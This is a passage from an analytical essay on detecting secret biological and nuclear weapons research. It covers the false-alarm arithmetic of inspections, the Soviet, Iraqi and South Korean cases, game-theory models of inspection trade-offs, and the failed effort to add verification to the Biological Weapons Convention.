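Large programmes fit the lists better than small ones. Bunkers, heavy transport and weapon-filling machines appear only when a country is preparing to produce weapons. When Iraq restarted its biological weapons research in 1985, it had a staff of ten by the end of the year and one 150-litre fermenter. In 1988 eight workers at Taji, north of Baghdad, began making botulinum toxin in a 450-litre fermenter, still below the size on the American list.

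In 1993 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published its own list of indicators, which set a lower threshold by including any fermenter of more than 50 litres. Another indicator was an outbreak of a dangerous disease in a region where it does not normally occur. This had happened in the Soviet Union in 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Leitenberg observed that the list would always have identified the Soviet programme, but he thought it described the maximum that a large and ambitious programme might contain. Iraq's small team would have met the 50-litre indicator, but so would many vaccine makers and breweries.

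Inspectors can also go wrong when a site lacks a feature they expect. In April 1994 a United Nations team visited Al Hakam, a plant in the Iraqi desert that had produced thousands of litres of anthrax in 1990. According to Tim Trevan, a former UN official whose account is summarised in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007), the team's report concluded that Iraq could not use the plant to make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. Other inspectors were furious. Iraq had accepted risks to its workers that the team thought would rule out production.

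### The arithmetic of rare violations

Even a good inspection method produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that five of 10,000 laboratories are doing illicit work, and that an inspection detects 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent laboratories. Inspecting all 10,000 would flag about four violators and 200 innocent laboratories.

If inspectors visit every laboratory, they will on average catch four of the five violators. They will also flag about 200 of the 9,995 innocent laboratories. The chance that any given alarm is correct is therefore

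4 / (4 + 200) ≈ 0.02,

or about one in fifty. For half the alarms to be correct, inspectors would have to reduce their error rate from one innocent laboratory in 50 to one in 2,500.

A second inspection of the flagged laboratories would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first inspection's, leaving about three true alarms and four false ones. But a laboratory wrongly flagged because of its military funding and exhaust filters will still have both, so the second team may make the same mistake.

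Few inspectorates could visit 10,000 laboratories anyway. If they visit 200 a year at random, each illicit laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of a visit and a 1.6 per cent chance of exposure. The chance of exposing at least one of the five in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.016)⁵ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 per cent. Over ten years it rises to 55 per cent, if all five continue their work. If there were only one illicit laboratory, the chance of finding it within ten years would be about 15 per cent.

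A tip changes these odds. The last row of the table gives the odds if an informant has narrowed the search for one illicit laboratory to 50 sites.

| Choice of sites | Number visited | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory | 10,000 | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Random, in one year | 200 | 0.08 | 4 | 2% |
| Guided by a tip | 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 45% |

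Supporters of inspections argue that even a low chance of discovery can deter a government, since exposure would hurt it more than the weapons would help. Koblentz replies that this assumes biological weapons have little military value, and that a government determined to upset the existing order may see more value in them. The argument is also weaker if most alarms are false, because a guilty government can claim that the alarm about it is false too.

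False alarms can come from outsiders as well as inspectors. In June 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German armed forces' medical laboratories of moving into offensive research. Its main evidence included a strain of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease that several countries had studied as a weapon, with added resistance to two antibiotics. Leitenberg explains that the Germans had received the strain, already resistant, from a Swedish defence laboratory, which used the resistance genes as markers, a common way to pick out modified bacteria. Neither antibiotic was a preferred treatment for the disease. Working this out required knowing the strain's history, which an inspector could not have learned by looking at the laboratory.

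### The Soviet programme

The table shows how long it took to expose work in the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Korea. It can include only work that was eventually exposed, so the typical delay for secret research may be longer.

| Work | Start | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons work under civilian cover | 1973 | A defector, in 1989 | 16 years |
| Iraq's restarted biological weapons programme | 1985 | Purchase records, then an admission in July 1995 | 10 years |
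| South Korean chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979 | An inquiry based on open sources, in 2004 | 25 years |
| South Korean plutonium separation | 1982 | Particles in samples taken in 1997, then an admission in 2004 | 15 years to the first evidence, 22 to the admission |
| South Korean laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | A declaration in August 2004 | 4 years |

The Soviet Union hid much of its programme in Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical organisation created in 1973. It formally belonged to a civilian ministry and made ordinary medical products, but many of its managers were military officers. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg 1996) puts Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000 in the 1980s, although nobody outside knew how many of them worked on weapons. The programme also stored production equipment at civilian plants, ready for use at short notice. A satellite photograph could not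 have exposed such a plant, because it was a real drug factory and would have looked like one.

American intelligence partly detected the programme. In 1963 analysts believed the Soviet Union had an active research effort, but they had found no factory for mass production. Koblentz quotes a 1970 government review that called useful intelligence on production and stockpiling "nonexistent". From 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of breaking the convention, and American officials had leaked the names of some sites to the press. But the United States did not know how large the programme was or how much of it was under civilian cover.

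In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad with about 400 staff, defected to Britain. His information led British and American analysts to double their estimate of the number of Soviet biological weapons facilities. President Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. In January 1992 his Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention.

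A defector's information also goes out of date. Leitenberg cites a Russian newspaper report that after Pasechnik left, managers destroyed some of the stored production equipment and moved the rest. Later defectors reported that offensive work was continuing. In 1994 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated the workforce at anywhere from 6,500 to 25,000. The range was so wide that Leitenberg doubted whether anyone knew what each site was doing.

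Even the Soviet leadership had trouble finding out what its own laboratories were doing. In May 1990 Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop weapons research. Koblentz recounts that its head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole inserted into the order and then kept it from the directors of the institutes. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought the Kremlin had no reliable way to check what the military told it.

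### Iraq under inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had unusually strong powers under a Security Council ban. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies, describes an authority to go anywhere at any time that later inspectors are unlikely to receive. Iraq is therefore a test of detection under very favourable conditions.

Until mid-1995, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme by claiming that ten people had carried out a small defensive research programme between 1985 and 1990. According to its later account, reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it had first set up a biological weapons programme in 1975, closed it three years later, and begun again in 1985. The research team grew to about 18 after moving to Al Salman, near Baghdad, in 1987. Production started in 1989 at Al Hakam, a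 site American intelligence had not identified when the 1991 Gulf War began. By then, Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

Inspectors made progress when they shifted their main focus from buildings to supplies. In autumn 1994 they reviewed all their information and tried to account for Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. They also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to the Federation of American Scientists website. They found 22 tonnes of unused medium, but about another 20 tonnes were missing. Iraq said hospitals had used the missing medium for diagnosis. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, inspectors rejected this explanation because the types and amounts were wrong for Iraqi hospitals and suggested industrial-scale production. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* recounts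 that Iraq also supplied purchase records that turned out to be forged.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive purposes, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then blamed him for hiding information, and on 17 August it admitted filling bombs and warheads with the agents. Three days later inspectors obtained a large collection of documents. The inspectors conclude in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for four years.

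Koblentz attributes the most important discoveries about biological weapons programmes to defectors, including Kamel. For Iraq this is only partly right, because the missing growth medium had helped to force an admission before Kamel defected. But the medium revealed mass production, and a team of ten with a few flasks would have used so much less that inspectors might never have noticed.

The monitoring system had to cover far more sites than the five that inspectors knew had played a significant part in the weapons programme. In 1995 it covered 79, including 35 research institutions and universities and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. In about six months inspectors made more than 150 visits, over 20 of them to Al Hakam, and they had 22 cameras running at three sites.

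Informants can also report weapons programmes that do not exist. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger than in 1991. Much of the evidence for mobile production plants came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. After the invasion, the CIA described two captured trailers as the strongest evidence yet of a hidden programme. Other American and British experts disagreed, and the main alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Investigators found no stocks of biological weapons.

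### South Korea's nuclear experiments

Unlike most biological experiments, nuclear experiments can leave lasting physical evidence. Particles of uranium and plutonium can remain for decades, and their composition indicates how they were made. Even so, South Korean scientists hid several small experiments from the IAEA for years.

In April and May 1982, scientists in Seoul dissolved 2.5 kilograms of uranium they had irradiated in a research reactor and tried to separate the plutonium. The reactor was already under IAEA inspection. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea reported on 31 May that the uranium was still in the reactor core. South Korea later declared the material as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

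In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium in samples from the site. The sampling technique was fairly new, so officials treated the result cautiously. When they raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted to the experiment in March 2004.

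The other main experiments used lasers to enrich uranium. Atoms of uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can give an electric charge to only one of them. A charged plate then collects the charged atoms. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had developed the method for other metals. Between January and May 2000 they used it on uranium, producing about 200 milligrams enriched to an average of 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent.

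The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and continued to say the laser programme had used no nuclear material. On 23 August it declared the experiments under a new agreement with the IAEA. The government said it had learned of them only that June. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the research institute thought it could hide the experiments because the amount of uranium was so small.

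The enriched uranium contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's rough measure of what a country would need for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, over a million times as much. The agency's governing board called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant, according to IAEA (2004). The experiments mattered more for the knowledge gained than for the material produced, since some 14 scientists had shown that their equipment could enrich uranium.

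### What publications reveal

*The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz 2004) traces South Korea's laser research through journals, conference papers and patents, and finds published experiments on uranium vapour from the early 1990s onwards. These papers cast doubt on the government's assurance that the programme had used no nuclear material. They showed that South Korea had most of the skills needed to enrich uranium, but not that it had done so. Gorwitz also wrote after the government had admitted the enrichment, when it was much easier to know which papers mattered.

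The best evidence that publications can reveal secret research is Peierls's success in following Germany's wartime atomic work. Peierls, who was working on the British bomb project, looked at scientific papers and the lecture lists that German universities still published. The lists showed most of the leading physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme.

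The conditions were unusually favourable. Peierls could assume the purpose of the research, as Leitenberg noted, and he knew many of the people in nuclear physics, which was a small field. He also knew what a bomb project would require, because he had helped to start one. Despite his conclusion, the Allied governments continued to fear a German bomb until late 1944, when an American mission in Strasbourg captured scientists' papers that showed how little progress Germany had made.

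A sudden drop in publications can also reveal secret research, and one of the American lists includes it as a signature. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Joseph Stalin in April to urge a Soviet bomb project. His guess was correct, though Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

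Flerov could notice the gap because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, with dozens of papers published in a short time. In a less active field, scientists may stop publishing because their grant has ended, they have changed jobs or a company wants to patent the results. A government that knows a gap in publication can reveal secret work can also let its scientists go on publishing harmless work.

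### What states have to declare

Traditional nuclear inspections check whether a state has accounted for its nuclear material. South Korea therefore had to report its laser research to the IAEA only when scientists put uranium in the equipment. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, also requires states to declare some research that involves no nuclear material. The Arms Control Association notes that such agreements also give inspectors wider access. South Korea's agreement took effect in February 2004, and the country disclosed the laser experiments in its first declaration. The prospect of inspectors taking samples probably encouraged the disclosure.

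The research entries cover a narrow range of work. A state must give the location and a general description of any research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, that the government funds, authorises or controls. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, but only on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of nuclear waste. The definition of research and development excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as medical and agricultural applications.

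Excluding basic research spares physics departments much paperwork, but someone has to decide where basic research ends. A scientist studying how uranium vapour absorbs light could describe the work as basic spectroscopy or as a step towards laser enrichment. The definition also covers only the fuel cycle, so the declaration would not have to include a team designing the explosives for a nuclear bomb without using nuclear material.

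The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts some laboratory work from declaration and routine inspection if the quantities are small. Its strictest controls apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals such as nerve agents that have few peaceful uses. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without either requirement. Above that amount, the state has to declare the laboratory. The exemption does not cover work on protection against chemical weapons, however small the amount.

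The 100-gram threshold is easy to apply, and it keeps inspectors out of thousands of university laboratories. But about 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is still dangerous. That amount is too small for a military arsenal but enough to learn how to make the agent and test its properties. Making even a gram for use as a weapon remains illegal, but no declaration would draw attention to it.

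A declaration can also be wrong because the government does not know what its own laboratories have done. South Korea said that only the head of the research institute had authorised the laser experiments. CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy such material, and Congress discovered it only in 1975.

Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have had gaps too. In October 1987 the Soviet Union reported five laboratories under its defence ministry, while Biopreparat's role in the weapons programme remained secret. Even openly declared sites can be confusing. In 1996 Cuba gave the other parties a list of nine leading biological institutes, while its annual declarations named four with high-containment laboratories. Only two institutes were on both lists, making eleven in all. A private American group toured nine Cuban sites in October 2002, but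 these included only five of the eleven institutes and two of the four with high-containment laboratories.

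## What inspections of laboratories reveal and cost

Governments find a declaration easier to trust if inspectors can visit the laboratory, but they may learn much more than whether it is working on weapons. Records of which bacteria a company grows may show how it makes a profitable vaccine, and a defence laboratory's work may show which diseases an army cannot protect its soldiers against. A government that is keeping a treaty can therefore have good reasons to turn inspectors away, and other governments may take its refusal as a sign of guilt.

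### A model of the trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from an agreement that leaves them equally matched with fewer weapons. Rivals seldom make such agreements, and fear of cheating cannot fully explain why, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect any site. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why states refuse to allow such open inspections.

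In the model, one state might build a new weapon and a second state monitors the first. In each round, the monitoring state either proposes how to divide whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the proposal. If it accepts, it can still work on the weapon in secret. A round of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the work fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are in the country.

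Under a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms in exchange for restraint and withdraws them if it finds out that the other state has cheated. Cheating does not pay as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict and arms spending, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if the other state caught it. Both come a round later, so δ, a number slightly below one, discounts them. The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

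Suppose S is 4, G is 10, k is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. If each round of secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success, the monitoring state needs at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the monitoring state needs a 57 per cent chance of detection, because it has fewer rounds in which to catch the cheat.

In the model, openness also has an upper limit. Inspectors learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, such as where to aim its missiles. If they learn enough, the inspecting state will do better by breaking the deal and using the information. The other state knows this and refuses to be that open. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is still safe for the inspected state. States can avoid the problem if satellites and spies are good enough to deter cheating without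 inspections.

Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The obstacle to a deal is that inspectors would also see other things.

### The trade-off in practice

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. They limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and British officials feared they would find that Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The wider disarmament talks failed.

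In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that the INF Treaty allow inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into American factories on those terms. The final treaty limited the inspections. At one Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

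Inspectors in Iraq could uncover secrets that affected Saddam Hussein's survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with his security. Many American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

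Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about Iraq is plausible, since recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The claim about the war is harder to establish, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and some in Washington wanted it whatever inspectors found.

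Other political conditions also affect whether governments reach agreements. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that governments are interested enough in new talks to get as far as arguing over inspections. According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

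For laboratories, the model's weakest assumption is that enough access would make detection certain. This is reasonable for missiles, which inspectors can count, but in a biology laboratory inspectors may see every flask and still disagree about what the work is for. The basic model also leaves out false alarms, a serious problem for laboratory inspections. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished even if it complied.

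### Where laboratories fit

Nearly all technology is dual-use, yet states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one use will see many others.

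| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreements without inspections or with tight limits on them, as with warships and combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with the production of nuclear material | A "dead zone", as with biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and drones |

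A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this shift to better satellites. Satellites improved in the same years that the missiles moved into silos, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

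A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By the 1980s, armies and businesses used satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

Nuclear and biological laboratories are both hard to judge from outside, but they differ in what an inspector would learn inside. A visitor to an enrichment laboratory learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so reduce the risk of an attack. A biological laboratory uses methods and equipment that are also used in medicine, farming and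 industry, so an inspection may expose valuable secrets in several fields.

A university department that publishes its results has few secrets to lose. A drug company has many commercial secrets, and a biodefence laboratory has military ones, though individual laboratories vary a good deal within these categories. The laboratories that most need inspection therefore often have the strongest reasons to resist it.

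How much access inspectors need also depends on the stage of work. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires a few large plants, while weapons design involves small explosive experiments that scientists could carry out on many military bases and pass off as conventional tests. Inspectors would need to enter more places, and more sensitive ones, to detect these experiments. Laboratory research usually presents inspectors with the same problem.

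Vaynman and Volpe's evidence covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes, more than most studies do, but only five of the technologies fall in the dead zone, and the researchers classified each one themselves. They predict that agreements in the dead zone will fail, and they too readily count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it cannot be verified. States did agree to the convention, apparently because most of them saw little military value in the weapons. The theory explains why the convention lacks inspections better than it explains when states will agree to a ban.

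### The first visits to Soviet laboratories

Between 1991 and 1994, British, American and Russian teams inspected one another's biological sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). They began after Vladimir Pasechnik defected and Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them. In 1990 Gorbachev invited both countries to see sites belonging to Biopreparat, the civilian cover for the Soviet weapons programme.

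The governments then spent months negotiating which sites the team could visit, for how long and under what conditions. The Soviet side used the time to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors went to four research institutes that Pasechnik had known well.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the inspectors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, claiming that quarantine rules applied. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs through the air. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines ground salt. The fourth institute, at Chekhov, studied immunology.

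The Soviet Union demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites, three of which had helped to make or test biological weapons before 1969. The team saw old storage bunkers, derelict machines for filling weapons and partly dismantled test chambers. The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping its programme in reserve. Ken Alibek, who was on the Soviet team, wrote in his memoir that the tour convinced him the American programme was over, but that his superiors wanted a report saying the opposite.

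### The Trilateral Agreement and its collapse

In September 1992, eight months after Boris Yeltsin's admission about the Soviet programme, the US, the UK and Russia reached the Trilateral Agreement. In their joint statement, Russia said that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30 per cent. Leitenberg points out that Yeltsin and his military adviser had promised in February to stop the research and its funding altogether.

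Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The agreement also provided for working groups on past programmes, scientific exchanges and the conversion of weapons plants. According to Kelly, only the visits took place, because the talks soon centred on access to military sites.

In November 1992 a Russian commission held an inquiry at the institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the current work, and the observers left frustrated.

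In October 1993 and January 1994, the visitors went to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for a second time, Obolensk. They were entitled to visit four sites, but the two sides argued about what counted as a site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russia treated each organisation as a separate site, so the visitors could enter a neighbouring organisation's building only if they gave up one of their other visits.

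The physical evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk was nevertheless hard to explain away. The visitors found large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapon-filling machines. Containment was also much stricter than the current work required. CISSM (2013), a presentation on the Soviet programme, lists Berdsk and Omutninsk as production and mobilisation plants, and Obolensk as an institute for research on bacteria. At the research institutes, the arguments had been more about what scientists were using their equipment for.

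Russian teams then went to two Pfizer sites and an animal disease laboratory in the United States, and to Evans Medical in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been an anthrax plant in the Second World War, and the remains of the plant clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. Government advisers helped it handle Russian requests for access comfortably, and it showed that it was not making weapons.

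No further visits took place. In 1994 the countries argued over rules that would limit each visit to two days and define each site narrowly. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia eventually gave them an account in return, but it fell far short of what they expected. At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to open its military laboratories. Leitenberg records that visits planned for that August had still not happened a year later. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply. Both governments had other business that seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed.

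Kelly thought the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account and shown that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, though they produced no "smoking gun". They succeeded partly because defectors had told the teams where to go and what to look for, so they are much weaker evidence that inspectors could have discovered the programme without such help. The visits also could not establish whether Russia had stopped, because its military laboratories remained closed to inspectors.

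Russia's refusal also shows why denying inspectors access is poor evidence of weapons work. A government may be protecting legitimate military secrets, hiding weapons work or doing both. Soviet officials obstructed inspectors to hide a weapons programme, and to outsiders this looked much the same as Iraq's obstruction after it had suspended its programmes.

### Managed access

Inspectors and their hosts can try to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy through managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the tests that inspectors run on samples. It may also limit how many rooms inspectors can enter, while letting them choose which ones. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means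 that anything it keeps hidden is not being used to violate the treaty.

Choosing rooms at random keeps most of a site private, but inspectors may miss a small activity. If they can enter ten rooms in a building of 100, they have a 10 per cent chance of entering the only room where scientists are doing illicit work. If the work occupies five rooms, their chance of entering at least one rises to 42 per cent. Random access is therefore better suited to finding a production line than a small research team.

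The Trilateral Agreement also used managed access. Kelly concluded that managed access had failed in Russia because it requires a high level of cooperation. When hosts have already given implausible explanations for what visitors can see, the visitors will suspect whatever is covered. The rules that can help an honest government prove its case can also help a dishonest one hide evidence.

### The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention

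In 1991 the parties to the convention began looking for a way to verify compliance. A group of experts known as VEREX spent the next two years examining the technical options. It identified 21 possible measures, from monitoring publications to inspecting sites, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. In 1994 the parties set up another group to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began the following year.

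In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. Each state would have declared its biodefence programme, its laboratories with the highest level of containment, its main vaccine plants and certain work with listed microbes. A new international organisation would then have had three main ways to check:

- Visits to declared sites chosen at random, with two weeks' notice. The host would decide how much the visitors saw.
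- Questions about unclear or missing declarations, with a visit if the answers did not settle the matter.
- Investigations of suspected violations, either at a facility or where an unusual outbreak of disease had occurred. An investigation of a facility would have needed the approval of a majority on the organisation's executive council.

The text allowed at most 120 visits a year worldwide. With so much notice and so little access, a random visit could seldom have caught a careful cheat. Supporters hoped that visits would make false declarations riskier and give governments a regular way to ask questions. A state running a secret programme in a declared laboratory would have had to move or disguise the work. An undeclared laboratory would have faced only the other two procedures.

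American drug companies objected strongly to routine visits. They feared that inspectors would learn about valuable strains and production methods, that visitors might contaminate sterile areas, and that the public would suspect any company that was inspected. Their trade association would accept investigations only when there was specific evidence of a violation. Kelly traced much of this hostility to the Russian visits to Pfizer. He thought those visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they sent "shock waves" through the industry.

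Trial inspections elsewhere gave more encouraging results. In the early 1990s Britain held a trial inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands held a joint one at a large vaccine factory. British officials came to believe that managed access could protect trade secrets and still give inspectors useful information, and the visit to Evans Medical supported this view.

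These results may be consistent with Pfizer's reaction. The trials mainly tested whether a cooperative host could protect its secrets, and it seems that it could. They could provide much less evidence about whether inspectors would catch a host that was lying. Pfizer was responding to a foreign government's visit, under rules that its own government had agreed to without much experience of the industry. Better preparation might have reduced the company's fears, but it would not have made the inspections better at detecting weapons.

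### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected Tóth's text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the methods used to verify other treaties did not suit biology. He said the protocol would do little to help catch violators and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States thought that the protocol revealed too little to deter cheating and too much to be safe. Many of the protocol's supporters agreed that it was weak, but they partly blamed the United States, whose earlier objections had helped to weaken it. Few states had expected Washington to reject the negotiating process as well as the protocol (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*).

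The three secret biodefence projects reported in September 2001 led some observers to think that the United States had another motive for opposing the protocol, which was to keep others from examining questionable work (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). Leitenberg later reached a similar conclusion, according to *Bioweapons*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. The American government had openly said that it wanted to protect biodefence secrets, but it is harder to prove that it was also hiding work it thought might be illegal.

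The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn did not change the American position. At a conference of the parties in November, John Bolton accused Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea of having secret biological weapons programmes. The United States proposed national laws, a code of conduct for scientists and investigations of suspicious outbreaks, but the investigations would not have covered laboratories. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation demanded that the parties disband the group negotiating the protocol. The parties adjourned for a year to avoid complete failure.

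### Talks since 2001

For two decades after the resumed conference, the parties met regularly but did not negotiate about verification. Dando and Whitby consider those years wasted and expect that an effective convention will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. In 2022 the parties created a working group that could discuss compliance and verification again.

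In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it, or how other countries could check its results.

A computer system might compare declarations with publications, purchases, job advertisements and satellite photographs. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests this could be attractive because better outside analysis would raise the chance of detecting violations without sending anyone into a laboratory. It might also help inspectors choose which sites to visit. But the system would also raise false alarms, and it could not determine what an unexplained fermenter was for.

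An AI system inside a laboratory could also protect its secrets by examining confidential records and telling inspectors only whether they matched the declaration. This resembles the neutral third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest, which would reveal only whether a state was complying. The host would have to trust that the system did not leak, and the other states would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it or given it false records.

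The working group has made progress on more modest questions. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of its August session, delegates had marked 93.5 per cent of their draft report green or yellow, with green meaning agreed. This included almost all the disputed points on verification. However, those points describe what future talks on verification might cover, and would not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

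The draft would also help set up two permanent bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to promote cooperation. The group has only five working days in December 2026 to finish before its mandate expires. It needs consensus, and the convention had 189 parties by May 2025 (Lele, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement, "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun asking whether they could do more through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covers only the use of biological weapons and would give them no reason to inspect research.

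### The price of an inspection

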